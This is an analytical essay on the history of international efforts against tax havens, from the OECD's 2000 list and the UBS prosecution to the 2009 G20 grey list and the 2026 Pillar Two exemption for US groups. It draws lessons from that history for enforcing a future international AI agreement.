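On 5 January 2026, the OECD released a package called the "side-by-side" arrangement. According to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026), it exempts US-parented groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for fiscal years starting in 2026 or later. Other countries can in principle qualify, but the accounting firm RSM noted that only the United States qualified on the day of publication. American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes, and Grant Thornton warned that the full rules applied to them for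 2024 and 2025. The EU has confirmed that the package applies under its own minimum tax rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026).

The exemption weakens the tax by giving low-tax countries much less reason to charge American groups the top-up themselves. Previously, if a low-tax country did not collect the money, another government would. US tax still applies to these groups.

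In both 2001 and 2025, a new Republican administration objected within months to a project that its predecessor had supported, and the other members changed the rules to keep the United States involved. But in 2001 O'Neill accepted sanctions against havens only as a last resort and asked for changes that several other members also wanted. In 2025 the United States threatened its allies to protect its own companies.

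### Why one country matters so much

The strength of a joint threat is roughly the loss the target would suffer if the members carried it out, multiplied by the chance that they will. In finance, the United States accounts for a large part of that potential loss, and the other members are also less likely to act without it because some make their participation conditional on that of others. The Irish Times' *US pulls out of OECD tax controls* reported in 2001 that O'Neill's decision might disrupt an EU plan for exchanging data on savings, because member states had agreed to go ahead only if outsiders such as Switzerland and the United States made similar arrangements.

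The leading power can't completely block a campaign. The EU adopted its savings directive in 2003 and brought in Switzerland and several British territories, and the minimum tax still applies to companies from other countries. But a campaign without the leading power covers less, and its members have to choose between continuing with a weaker version and exempting the leading power to bring it back.

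An AI agreement would probably face American opposition more like that to the global minimum tax in 2025 than that to the OECD's project in 2001. O'Neill's dispute concerned Caribbean islands, and few American companies stood to pay much more tax because of the OECD's project. Many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American, as were many of the multinationals that the minimum tax was meant to reach. If a later administration decided that domestic oversight of those companies was sufficient, the other members would struggle to tell a small country with a data centre that its own oversight was not.

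## The demand for a level playing field

The havens on the OECD's 2000 list had a similar complaint about the rich countries that drew it up. In July 2000 the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands refused to reform unless other countries with similar tax systems had to do the same. They objected that the list left out Switzerland and Luxembourg, according to Accountancy Age's *Isle of Man commits to OECD reforms*. This demand became known as a level playing field, meaning that a haven would change its rules only if its competitors, including rich OECD members, changed theirs. The demand helped the havens delay reform, but it also reflected a real problem.

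### Why no haven wants to go first

Suppose havens A and B each earn 10 a year from foreign clients, 4 from clients who would stay in any case and 6 from clients who want secrecy. If A opens its books and B doesn't, A's secretive clients move to B. If both open, these clients have no better place to go, and half of them stay.

| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays closed | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 16, B earns 4 |
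| A opens | A earns 4, B earns 16 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

A loses 6 by opening if B stays closed and 9 if B has already opened. If they open together, each loses only 3.

If other countries impose a penalty of 4 a year on any haven that stays closed, both havens would rather open together and earn 7 than stay closed together and earn 6. But neither will open by itself. If B stays closed, A earns 4 by opening and 6 by staying closed. If B opens, A earns 7 by opening and 12 by staying closed. To get the havens to open one at a time, other countries would have to impose a penalty above 6 for the first and above 9 for the second. The last haven therefore has the strongest reason to hold out, even though its competitors have by then opened, as it asked.

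*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad 2010) presents a formal model of this problem. A home country, which stands for the OECD, tries to buy out two havens that compete for its residents' capital. Suppose the residents own 100 units of capital and the home country taxes it at 30 percent. Sixty units never leave, 10 would go only to haven A, 10 only to haven B, and 20 to whichever haven charges less for secrecy. Competition for those 20 units pushes the fees down until each haven earns 3. If one haven closes, the other can charge the full 30 percent on 30 units and earn 9.

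The home country can make a joint offer that pays out only if both havens accept. Neither haven can then hope to be the last one left, so 3 each is enough, or 6 in total. If the home country approaches the havens one after the other, it has to pay 3 to the first and 9 to the second. The total of 12 equals the tax it would recover on the 40 units that come home, so the purchase isn't worth making. Closing only one haven is worse than closing none, because the other raises its fees. Elsayyad and Konrad show that these results don't depend on the particular numbers if some capital is fully mobile and the government values tax revenue highly enough.

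Elsayyad and Konrad's "Fighting Multiple Tax Havens" concludes that a single "big bang" agreement with all the havens would cost less than the OECD's series of separate deals, and that early successes are a poor guide to how hard the last havens will be to persuade. If a campaign has to go one haven at a time, the paper recommends starting with the largest. It notes that most of the agreements havens signed after the G20's 2009 London summit were with smaller havens.

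Elsayyad and Konrad model the OECD as paying havens, mainly to keep the mathematics simple, but in practice it threatened them and paid them very little. They also treat the OECD as a single player, although its members disagreed throughout. The joint offer can fail because a haven that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too, so they suggest a small payment for any haven that accepts alone. If an offer to 40 havens required everyone's consent, each would have a veto, so a real agreement would probably have to take effect once most of the important ones had joined.

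The same could happen with AI. If most host countries accepted restrictions, the rest could charge more to host the work the others had given up. But a bank can accept a deposit the same day, while a compute haven would need more chips and power before it could take its rivals' customers, so member states would have more time to respond.

### The condition in the commitment letters

The havens wrote the demand into their letters to the OECD. In March 2002 the Bahamian finance minister, Sir William Allen, announced that the OECD had accepted his country's wording after months of negotiation. According to Allen's *Statement On The Agreement Of A Commitment Between The Bahamas And The OECD* (2002), the commitment was a framework for treaty negotiations, "provided that" all jurisdictions with which the Bahamas was "materially in competition", including OECD members, had assumed equivalent obligations.

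Because of those two words, the Bahamas owed other countries certain changes by a certain date only if dozens of other governments had acted first. Allen's statement doesn't specify who would decide which jurisdictions were material competitors or which obligations were equivalent, so the Bahamas could dispute both.

The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Letter of Commitment to OECD is Signed* (2002) lists three more conditions. The Bahamas wanted an equal part in the discussions to design the standards. It expected coordinated defensive measures against competitors, including OECD members, that failed to make an equivalent commitment. Its parliament also had to approve any change in the law.

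Jersey and Guernsey sent identical letters in February 2002. According to Mondaq (2002), the letters assumed that the OECD's defensive measures would apply to any jurisdiction, including a member state, that failed to make an equivalent commitment or meet the 1998 standards. This condition seems narrower than the Bahamian one, because it concerned the punishment of rivals and left the islands' own commitments in place. But the OECD was unlikely to punish Switzerland, and its failure to do so would have given the islands grounds to move slowly.

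The Isle of Man made its commitment in December 2000, before most others, and OECD (2000) announced it without mentioning a condition. By October 2002 the island had promised to sign an information agreement with any OECD country that asked for one. When the EU went further and proposed automatic exchange, the island made its support "subject to the level playing field concept" (Isle of Man Treasury, *Modifications to Taxation Strategy*, 2002). At a minimum, the Treasury wanted every EU member to implement the plan and Switzerland and the United States to adopt equivalent measures.

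By May 2002 most of the listed havens had made commitments to the OECD on condition of a level playing field, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Commitments, Sanctions, International Dialogue* (2002). Sharman's view that such promises were worth nothing goes a little too far, because the Bahamas signed its information agreement with the United States while it was still negotiating its letter to the OECD. The condition protected a haven better against requests from the OECD than against requests from the United States.

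### Four OECD members with bank secrecy

The condition was hard to meet because Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium were OECD members with bank secrecy laws. The OECD normally works by consensus, and a member that abstains from a report doesn't have to follow it. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *OECD Initiative* (2002) cited the dissent of four members, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Belgium and Portugal, as a reason for the Bahamas to pass no new laws until OECD members had adopted equivalent measures on the same timetable.

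The EU had the same difficulty. Under its draft savings directive, banks would report the interest they paid to residents of other member states, and those residents' tax offices would receive the data automatically. Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium, however, could instead withhold tax for seven years without naming the depositors. The Isle of Man Treasury expected all member states to be exchanging data by January 2011, but Luxembourg didn't switch until 2015.

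EU governments also insisted on a level playing field. They didn't want to lose deposits to the territories of fellow members, so they required Britain and others to make those territories adopt the same measures. Six outside countries, including Switzerland and the United States, had to adopt equivalent measures. The Isle of Man and the EU were therefore waiting for each other, and both were waiting for Switzerland and the United States. Britain could break part of this deadlock because it had power over its own territories, and the Isle of Man Treasury warned that London might "persuade" the island as it had persuaded Jersey. Mondaq's account denies that the British Treasury put pressure on Jersey.

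In 2005 the OECD added a rule to its model tax treaty that a country can't refuse to supply information just because a bank holds it. Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland reserved the right not to apply the rule. They gave up their reservations in March 2009, shortly before the G20 threatened sanctions. The small havens could then no longer use their best argument for waiting, that some OECD members hadn't accepted the rule themselves.

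### From invited guests to equal members

The OECD first answered the havens that the field was already becoming level. In 2002 the chair of its tax committee, Makhlouf, pointed to the large number of financial centres that had committed to the same principles. He added that defensive measures should keep centres that had not committed from gaining an advantage (OECD 2002). But many of the commitments depended on one another, so their number was weak evidence of a level field.

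The OECD's second answer was to let the havens help write the rules. Jurisdictions that made a commitment could attend the Global Forum, the OECD's forum for talks with non-members, and the Isle of Man and the Netherlands Antilles were invited to its March 2001 meeting. Eleven non-member jurisdictions, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, joined OECD members in a working group. ITPA's *Isle of Man Tax Information Exchange Agreements* describes the result, a model agreement published in April 2002. It wasn't binding and covered information exchange only on request. Havens that committed later had no part in drafting it, and some didn't accept it as an international standard.

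In 2003 the OECD accepted that there was no level playing field yet and agreed to work towards one with the havens. The Forum then compared the laws of 82 countries and published the results in 2006. This made it easier to see which countries were lagging, but it didn't oblige them to change their laws.

The havens also complained about the kind of treaty on offer. OECD members usually exchange information under double taxation treaties, which also protect investors from being taxed twice on the same income. Small financial centres mostly got tax information exchange agreements (TIEAs), which only require them to supply information. A haven could therefore hand over the same bank records as an OECD member without getting that protection for its investors.

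In September 2009 the Global Forum reorganised itself so that all members took part on an equal footing, and OECD members had to undergo the same reviews as the Cayman Islands. The Isle of Man joined that year, according to the OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2025). Jersey and the Isle of Man were active in a subgroup on the level playing field. The Government of Jersey quotes Jeffrey Owens, who ran the OECD's tax centre, praising their work. The havens now had an equal say in how the Forum applied its standard, but the OECD had already settled most of the standard's content.

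### The United States and the Common Reporting Standard

More than 100 jurisdictions, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Isle of Man, now exchange data on foreign-held accounts every year under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The United States has never joined. It gets similar data through FATCA, which imposes a 30 percent withholding tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that don't report their American customers.

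The United States sends its FATCA partners much less than it receives from them. Under the reciprocal version of the agreements, the Internal Revenue Service tells a partner country about bank interest paid to individuals who live there, and about some dividends and other American income. It doesn't send account balances or look for the owners behind a shell company. The French tax office should hear about the interest if a French resident has a savings account in Miami in her own name, but probably won't if she holds the account through a Delaware company.

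American officials can point out that the United States acted first and that the CRS borrowed heavily from FATCA. The United States also answers requests about named taxpayers, and in its reciprocal agreements it acknowledges the need to reach equivalent levels of information exchange and promises to support the necessary legislation. The Obama administration asked Congress for the power to collect account balances for this purpose, but Congress didn't grant it. Opponents of such legislation argue, much as the Heritage Foundation did in 2001, that foreign money would leave and that the United States has no duty to enforce other countries' taxes.

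The CRS also limits the effect of American non-participation. Banks in participating countries must identify the people behind many investment entities based in non-participating countries, so a French resident who holds a Swiss account through an American trust may still be reported to the French tax office. The remaining gap is mainly money that foreigners keep in the United States.

The critics have a strong reply to the first defence, because the United States promised equal exchange more than ten years ago and still hasn't provided it. It has also weakened its rules on shell companies. In 2021 Congress required many companies to report their true owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies.

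The EU makes automatic exchange of account data a condition for staying off its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions, and it treats the United States as meeting that condition, apparently because of the bilateral FATCA agreements. Yet for years it blacklisted American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, partly because they did not exchange this data automatically. Unlike these territories, the mainland does send some data, but a small independent state that sent as little as the United States, and received as much, would probably not have been treated the same way.

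By the test the Isle of Man set in 2002, the American position should have kept the island out of automatic exchange, but it joined anyway. Private Banker International reported that when the British prime minister David Cameron was pressing for more transparency, the island's chief minister said it supported a single global standard and the "level playing field objective". The havens evidently didn't need a completely level playing field. FATCA had already forced their banks to build reporting systems, Britain was pushing its territories, and Switzerland, a much closer competitor for many of them than the United States, was joining too.

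This is moderately encouraging for an AI agreement, because small host countries might tolerate an exemption for a great power if the agreement also bound their closest rivals. But the exemption would do more damage than it does in tax. Foreign savings in American banks are only one part of the world's offshore wealth, while the United States hosts a very large share of the computing an AI agreement would be meant to supervise.

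### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries objected more to the OECD writing the rules and then inviting others to apply them than to particular exceptions. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 125 to 48 to start work on a tax convention at the UN, where every state has a vote. African governments led the effort, and most rich countries voted against it. The United States left the negotiations in February 2025.

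The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), which the campaign group updates during the talks, describes a session in Nairobi in December 2026. Kenya, speaking for the African Group, proposed a new article on the right to tax and on cooperation when two countries' claims overlap. Norway, France and Switzerland worried that a proposal for sharing information would duplicate existing arrangements. Nigeria wanted a legal instrument that included the countries outside those arrangements. Zambia defended sharing what governments know about the use of trusts, foundations and holding companies. Sierra Leone complained that the draft article on taxing the very rich only "ensures effective discussion about taxation".

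In 2002 the Bahamas asked for an equal part in designing the standards, and the UN talks offer this to every state. The risk is that a body in which havens also vote will agree on weaker rules or take much longer to agree on any. France and Switzerland can fairly say that the existing exchange works well for its members, but it does little for a country that has never qualified for the data. A UN convention can't make the United States supply that data unless the United States rejoins the talks.

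## The prosecution of UBS and the end of Swiss bank secrecy

While the havens and the OECD argued about a level playing field, American prosecutors concentrated on UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland, which also owned banks and a big stockbroker in the United States. Switzerland had long refused to help foreign tax offices investigate ordinary tax evasion, but between February 2009 and the end of 2010 it gave the United States records on thousands of UBS accounts and accepted the OECD's standard for exchanging tax information on request.

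### How UBS served its undeclared clients

In 2000 UBS bought the American broker PaineWebber and joined the IRS's "qualified intermediary" system. The system lets a foreign bank hold American securities for foreign clients at reduced rates of withholding tax, and in return the bank must document who its clients are. The IRS accepted that Swiss law could stop a bank from naming its clients. American clients of UBS could therefore either sign a form that identified them to the IRS or stay anonymous and hold no American securities in the account.

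Most of those who wanted to stay anonymous gave up their American securities, but some wanted to keep both the securities and their anonymity. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009), UBS admitted that managers let its bankers refer these clients to outside lawyers and consultants, who set up companies in places such as Panama, Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands. The directors of each company signed a form declaring that the company owned the assets. UBS kept the form on file, although in some cases the American client still controlled the money. The bank's own guidelines prohibited staff from helping clients do this.

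About 45 to 60 bankers in Zurich, Geneva and Lugano looked after the American clients. They flew to the United States two or three times a year, for one to three weeks at a time, and tried to see three to five clients a day. According to an internal document, they made an estimated 3,800 such visits in 2004. They were not registered in the United States to give investment advice. They usually carried encrypted laptops, and UBS trained them to avoid detection by the authorities.

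UBS admitted to having 11,000 to 14,000 such clients, and prosecutors alleged about 17,000. By the bank's figures, the business brought in $120 million to $140 million a year. The division that included it held only 0.7 percent of the assets in UBS's wealth management business, so the bank was taking a large risk for a small part of its business.

Prosecutors also alleged that in July 2002 a manager told bankers how to reassure clients who were thinking of moving to another offshore bank. The bankers were to say that the American authorities would not press UBS for names, because it created jobs in the United States and could lobby there better than any other foreign bank. In fact, its American business made UBS easier to pressure, since a bank without one would have had much less to lose by refusing.

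### What Birkenfeld disclosed

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American, joined UBS's private bank in Geneva in 2001. One of his clients was the property developer Igor Olenicoff, who moved about $200 million to UBS and, according to prosecutors, avoided $7.3 million in tax. Birkenfeld told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that his trouble with the bank began in 2005, when he learned that its dealings with Americans violated its agreement with the IRS. He resigned that October.

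In March 2006 a former Geneva banker, evidently Birkenfeld, complained in a letter to UBS that its bankers routinely did what an internal legal document forbade, and that their managers encouraged it. UBS investigated but did not follow up the available evidence of its bankers' contacts with American clients, and found only "isolated instances" of misconduct. It later admitted that a thorough investigation would have uncovered violations of American law. Fearing the cost and the damage to the bank's reputation, the executives did not decide to wind the business down until August 2007.

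Birkenfeld took his information to the American authorities in 2007. As an insider, he could explain how the bankers travelled and found clients, and how the shell companies worked. A prosecutor later told the court that he doubted the government would have discovered the scheme without Birkenfeld.

The government prosecuted him anyway, saying he had withheld what he knew about Olenicoff. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in June 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in August 2009. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, accused the Justice Department of misleading the court at his sentencing and asked the department to withdraw its recommendation of prison. In 2012 the IRS paid him a reward of $104 million. Other bankers considering coming forward could see both the risk of prison and the chance of a large reward.

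### Asking for clients without names

Birkenfeld's evidence showed the IRS how UBS worked but did not identify most of its American clients. The tax treaty with Switzerland was little help in finding them because it covered only "tax fraud or the like", and Swiss law distinguished fraud, such as forging documents, from simply leaving income off a tax return. The IRS also could not easily justify a request about people it could not name.

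American law also allowed the IRS to use a "John Doe" summons, which orders a company to identify customers whose names the IRS does not know. The IRS needs a judge's permission to serve one. On 1 July 2008 a federal judge in Miami let it serve such a summons on UBS (U.S. Department of Justice, *Federal Judge Approves IRS Summons for UBS Swiss Bank Account Records*, 2008). UBS could not comply without breaking Swiss criminal law.

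The criminal case moved faster. In November 2008 a grand jury indicted Raoul Weil, the executive who had allegedly overseen the American business. On 18 February 2009 the Justice Department and UBS announced a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement prosecutors file a charge but suspend the case, and drop it if the company keeps its promises. UBS accepted one charge of conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to:

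- pay $780 million, made up of $380 million in profits from the business and $400 million in unpaid withholding tax, interest, penalties and restitution;
- stop serving American clients except through units registered in the United States;
- hand over at once the names and account records of a limited number of American clients, fewer than 300 by most accounts.

The agreement did not bind the prosecutors until UBS had delivered the names. They alone would decide whether the bank had broken its promises, and no court could review their decision. The prosecutors agreed not to act against UBS's American licences as long as the bank complied.

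The next day the department sued UBS to enforce the summons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Asks Court to Enforce Summons* (2009) put the number of hidden accounts at up to 52,000, of which about 32,000 held only cash. The February agreement allowed UBS to fight this suit through every appeal. But if UBS lost and still refused to comply, prosecutors could treat the refusal as a breach and revive the criminal case.

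### Why Switzerland gave way

In October 2008 the Swiss government had already put 6 billion francs into UBS, and the central bank had agreed to take over up to $60 billion of its bad securities, according to the Swiss Parliament's *The Swiss authorities under the pressure of the financial*. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, concluded that a criminal charge in the United States would threaten the bank's liquidity and therefore its survival. Banks borrow daily, and lenders and clients might have withdrawn their money long before any trial. UBS's balance sheet was more than three times the size of the Swiss economy.

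FINMA therefore ordered UBS to hand over the first set of names, and Swiss courts took more than two years to decide whether it had the right to. In January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the order unlawful. The court acknowledged how difficult the situation had been, according to FINMA's *Comment on the Federal Administrative Court ruling* (2010), but held that FINMA should have referred the decision to the Federal Council, the Swiss government. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court overturned this ruling in July 2011. It agreed that banking law alone did not give FINMA the power to lift customers' secrecy, but accepted that the emergency justified the order, because FINMA could reasonably expect an indictment to bankrupt the bank, with almost uncontrollable consequences for the economy.

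Nobody knows whether an indictment would have destroyed UBS. Companies worried about the precedent of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after prosecutors indicted it in 2002, although the US Supreme Court later overturned its conviction. But Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to a similar crime in 2014 and kept operating, because American regulators let it keep its licences. The prosecutors also had reason to hesitate in 2009, when a failure of UBS would have hurt American markets too. After consulting the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they gave up additional penalties because of the financial crisis. They might well have been bluffing about an indictment, but Switzerland had far more to lose if they were not.

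### The promise of March 2009

On 13 March 2009 the Federal Council announced that Switzerland would accept the exchange of tax information on request, withdraw its reservation to the OECD's model treaty and renegotiate its own treaties. *Switzerland to adopt OECD standard on administrative assistance in fiscal matters* (2009) described banking secrecy as "intact". That was partly true, because Switzerland would not send data automatically and a foreign tax office still needed a specific case. But Switzerland could no longer refuse to help just because the taxpayer had left income off a return without forging anything.

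The announcement came less than four weeks after the UBS agreement and three weeks before the G20 summit in London, so the prosecution and the coming summit may both have contributed to it. The other three OECD members with bank secrecy laws gave up their reservations in the same month, although no American prosecutor was threatening one of their largest banks. This suggests that the G20 did more to change the general rule, and that the prosecution explains why Switzerland handed over information about UBS clients before the new rule applied.

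The two governments signed a revised tax treaty in September 2009, but it took effect only in 2019 because the US Senate delayed its approval. Until then, the IRS had to work with the old treaty and its requirement of "tax fraud or the like".

### The settlement between the two governments

Switzerland told the Miami court that Swiss law prohibited UBS from obeying the summons and that it had prepared measures to enforce that law. The court suspended the case several times while the Swiss and US governments negotiated a settlement, which they signed on 19 August 2009.

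The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and the Swiss Confederation* replaced the summons with a treaty request. The IRS would describe the accounts it wanted without naming their owners, and the Swiss tax administration would decide each case. The two governments expected about 4,450 accounts to qualify, and Switzerland promised to finish within 360 days. The United States stopped enforcing the summons, and UBS did not have to make any further payment. Switzerland also offered to process requests about other banks if the facts were equivalent.

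Both governments could present this as a victory. Switzerland kept its own procedure and reduced the number of accounts from 52,000 to 4,450. American officials emphasised that the smaller group had once held as much as $18 billion, more than the $14.8 billion that UBS's documents showed for all the secret accounts in the mid-2000s. The two totals probably come from different dates, but they suggest that the IRS got most of the money it was after.

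The criteria covered clients living in the United States whose undisclosed accounts had exceeded 1 million francs at any point between 2001 and 2008, and Americans anywhere who owned accounts through offshore companies. Both categories required a reasonable suspicion of tax fraud or the like. The governments kept the criteria secret for 90 days, so until then clients could not tell whether Switzerland would hand over their account details.

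Clients could still come forward under an IRS programme until the IRS received their data from Switzerland. In the programme, someone with $1 million in an undeclared account would pay a $200,000 penalty, plus the unpaid tax, interest and a further charge on the tax. Outside it, the penalty for wilfully failing to report the account could reach $500,000 for each year. By November about 14,700 taxpayers had come forward, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *UBS Targets Come Into Focus* (2009). Not all of them were UBS clients, but that is more than three times the number of accounts in the settlement, so the clients' fear of discovery was at least as useful to the IRS as the names themselves.

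### The vote in parliament

In January 2010 a UBS client won a test case in the Federal Administrative Court. The judges held that even serious and continued tax evasion did not count as "tax fraud or the like" under the treaty, and that a settlement between governments could not change this. The Swiss government could no longer keep its promise to the United States unless parliament gave the settlement the force of a treaty.

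The two governments revised the text in March, and the Swiss parliament took it up in June. The upper house approved it by 31 votes to 9, but the lower house first rejected it by 104 to 76. According to Swissinfo, the Social Democrats were holding out for restrictions on banks that were "too big to fail", while the Swiss People's Party objected to limits on managers' bonuses. Both parties were using the settlement to bargain over Swiss bank regulation.

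On 15 June the lower house dropped its opposition and approved the agreement by 81 votes to 61, with 53 abstentions, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Parliament approves UBS Agreement* (2010). Two days later both houses decided not to allow a referendum, which would have delayed the handover and might have stopped it. The Swiss tax administration finished its review by the August deadline. The IRS withdrew the summons for good on 15 November 2010, by which time prosecutors had dropped the criminal charge.

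### Other banks

Prosecutors next went after banks that had taken in clients leaving UBS. Wegelin, founded in 1741, was the oldest private bank in Switzerland and had no branch in the United States. But it held a correspondent account at UBS in Connecticut, which it let other Swiss banks use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing of Ex Parte Petition for Leave to Serve* shows that the government wanted the names of Americans with accounts at any of these banks. The government also seized about $16 million from the account.

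Wegelin sold most of its business in January 2012, shortly before its indictment. It pleaded guilty a year later and then closed. Its owners evidently did not expect the bank to survive a criminal case, even though it had no American licences to lose.

In August 2013 the American and Swiss governments announced a programme for the remaining Swiss banks. Banks already under criminal investigation could not join. A bank that thought it might have broken American tax law could report its American accounts, pay a penalty and receive a promise that the US Justice Department would not prosecute it. A bank with a clean record could ask for a letter saying that it was not a target. Participants also had to report where the money went when Americans closed their accounts, which gave prosecutors leads to other banks.

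The penalty depended on when a bank had taken the money. A bank paid 20 percent of the highest value of the undeclared accounts it already held on 1 August 2008, 30 percent for accounts opened from then until the end of February 2009, and 50 percent for later ones. A bank with $100 million in the first group, $20 million in the second and $10 million in the third would owe $31 million. The dates follow the UBS case, so that the highest rate applied to clients taken after the case was widely known. A bank could reduce its penalty by showing that clients had declared their accounts or had come forward at its urging.

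| Case | Payment | What happened to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2009 | $780 million | It left the business, and prosecutors dropped the charge in 2010 |
| Wegelin, 2013 | About $74 million, including the seized money | It pleaded guilty and closed |
| Credit Suisse, 2014 | $2.6 billion | It pleaded guilty and kept its American licences |
| Swiss bank programme, 2015–2016 | $1.36 billion from 80 banks | Each bank admitted its conduct and avoided prosecution |
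| Credit Suisse Services, 2025 | About $511 million | It pleaded guilty; UBS had owned it since 2023 |

The 80 banks paid $17 million each on average. Two of them, BSI and Union Bancaire Privée, together paid nearly 30 percent of the total, so most of the others paid much less than the average.

Credit Suisse could not use the programme because prosecutors were already investigating it. In May 2014 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to help clients file false tax returns. Senator Carl Levin, who had questioned O'Neill about tax havens in 2001, criticised the prosecutors for not making the bank hand over its clients' names.

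Credit Suisse's 2014 guilty plea did not stop its conduct. In May 2025 a unit of the bank also pleaded guilty and admitted that it had helped clients hide more than $4 billion in at least 475 accounts, partly after 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Service AG Plea Agreement* (2025) treats this as a breach of the earlier plea. The 2014 fine was very large, but Credit Suisse had also learned that it could plead guilty and stay in business.

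### Where the method stops working

Prosecutors need to be able to reach something the firm cannot do without. Wegelin shows that a single correspondent account can be enough. A firm that needs nothing from the prosecuting country has little reason to fear it, and the same would be true of an AI developer in a haven. Many banks also protected themselves by turning Americans away, which solved the problem for the United States but let French and German clients keep their accounts. In 2010 Congress passed FATCA, which created a standing threat against all foreign banks without requiring proof of a crime by each one.

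The first case also needed an insider, because UBS had trained its staff to leave few traces and its own inquiry had found almost nothing. Later cases were easier to build, because thousands of clients came forward and told the IRS which banks and advisers had helped them. Evidence that makes a bank settle may still not convince a jury. Jurors in Florida acquitted Weil in 2014, but prosecutors never had to prove their cases against UBS and the other banks at trial, because the banks settled or pleaded guilty.

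Finally, the prosecuting country has to be large. France prosecuted UBS, which had a subsidiary there. A Paris court ordered the bank to pay €4.5 billion in 2019, but UBS appealed twice and settled for €835 million in 2025, more than ten years after the investigation began. Losing its French business would have hurt UBS but would not have threatened its survival, so the bank could risk fighting the case in court, which it had not dared to do in the United States in 2009.

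## The 2009 grey list and its twelve-agreement test

France could not threaten UBS's survival alone, but it could ask other large economies to threaten all the havens at once. At the G20 summit in London on 2 April 2009, France and Germany were the most vocal in demanding a crackdown, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper. The G20 threatened sanctions, and the same day the OECD published a list of jurisdictions that shared too little tax information. The havens then signed hundreds of treaties, which seem to have moved some of the hidden money to other havens and brought little of it home.

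### How the financial crisis raised the stakes

Governments took a new interest in tax havens because they wanted more revenue during the recession and a sounder financial system, according to *The OECD Initiative on Tax Havens* (Jackson, 2010), a report for the US Congress. Two scandals added to the pressure. In 2008 Germany investigated 600 to 700 citizens who had reportedly put money into banks in Liechtenstein and used trusts there to evade tax, and the UBS case followed. The G20 had already promised in Washington in November 2008 to protect the financial system from uncooperative jurisdictions, according to the Global Governance Program at the University of Toronto.

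Some of the most stubborn governments accepted the standard of exchanging information on request in March 2009, before the leaders met in London. They included Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco, the only three jurisdictions still on the OECD's 2002 list of uncooperative havens, and the four OECD members with bank secrecy laws.

The leaders said in their communiqué that they stood ready to use sanctions and that "the era of banking secrecy is over". The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) mostly repeats the defensive measures the OECD had proposed in 2000, such as withholding taxes and denied deductions. The main addition was a request that international institutions and development banks review their investment policies, and Swissinfo reported that a country could lose World Bank or IMF funding.

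The declaration offered these measures for countries "to consider", so it bound nobody, and the OECD pointed out that it had no power to impose sanctions itself. But the threat was more credible than in 2001 because the United States now supported it. In May President Obama announced his own proposals against tax havens, and the G20 later said it would be ready to use countermeasures from March 2010.

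### How the OECD drew up the list

The OECD counted agreements to sort 84 jurisdictions that the Global Forum had surveyed. A jurisdiction had "substantially implemented" the standard once it had signed twelve agreements that allowed exchange on request, either TIEAs or ordinary tax treaties with a suitable clause. The list that the OECD (2009) published on the day of the summit had three groups, which the press called white, grey and black.

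| Group | Number | Examples, with agreements signed |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially implemented the standard | 40 | Germany, the United States, Jersey, Barbados |
| Promised to, but had too few agreements | 38 | Cayman Islands (8), Bermuda (3), Switzerland (0), Singapore (0) |
| Had not promised | 4 | Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines, Uruguay |

The 42 jurisdictions in the second and third groups are the havens that fell short, though the OECD used the term "tax haven" for only 30 of them, those that had met its criteria in 2000. It called others, such as Switzerland and Luxembourg, "other financial centres". Still, the list put OECD members with bank secrecy alongside the Bahamas, as the small havens had been demanding since 2000. Hong Kong and Macao got gentler treatment, appearing only in a footnote to the entry for China, where the OECD said that they had committed to the standard.

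The list also shows how little the promises of 2000 to 2003 had produced. Fourteen havens that had committed by 2003, including Panama and Belize, had signed no agreements six or more years later. The 30 havens had 45 agreements in total.

The OECD's *Countering Offshore Tax Evasion* (2009) admits that no strict cutoff was possible and calls twelve agreements a good indicator at the time. The OECD said it would also look at whether a jurisdiction had signed with useful partners, kept signing and applied its agreements. A count has advantages over the OECD's vague 1998 criteria because anyone can check it and a government that falls short knows exactly what to do.

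### Five days, then 300 treaties

Within five days of the summit, all 42 havens had promised to comply, but 38 of them had done so before the leaders met, many in 2002. The remaining four, which made up the black group, told the OECD that they would propose the necessary legislation that year, according to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *Four more countries commit to OECD tax standards*. The black group was then empty, so the G20's threat of sanctions no longer applied to any haven.

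The treaties that havens signed are better evidence that the threat worked. Between April and mid-July, Luxembourg went from no agreements to at least twelve, and the British Virgin Islands from three to eleven. Johannesen and Zucman count more than 300 treaties signed by the world's havens between the summit and the end of 2009. The OECD arranged joint negotiations for small jurisdictions in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which by its count led to more than 100 agreements. By August 2010, 29 of the 42 had reached the threshold and left the list, according to the OECD's *Promoting Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2010).

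### What twelve agreements leave uncovered

A bilateral treaty covers only the two countries that sign it. A treaty between Jersey and France lets the French tax office ask Jersey about a French taxpayer, but it gives the Italian tax office no such right. Johannesen and Zucman's dataset has 52 havens and about 220 possible partners, so a complete network would need about 11,000 treaties. If every haven signed exactly twelve, there would be at most 624, or less than 6 percent of the complete network. Spread evenly, these would give each partner country treaties with fewer than three of the 52 havens.

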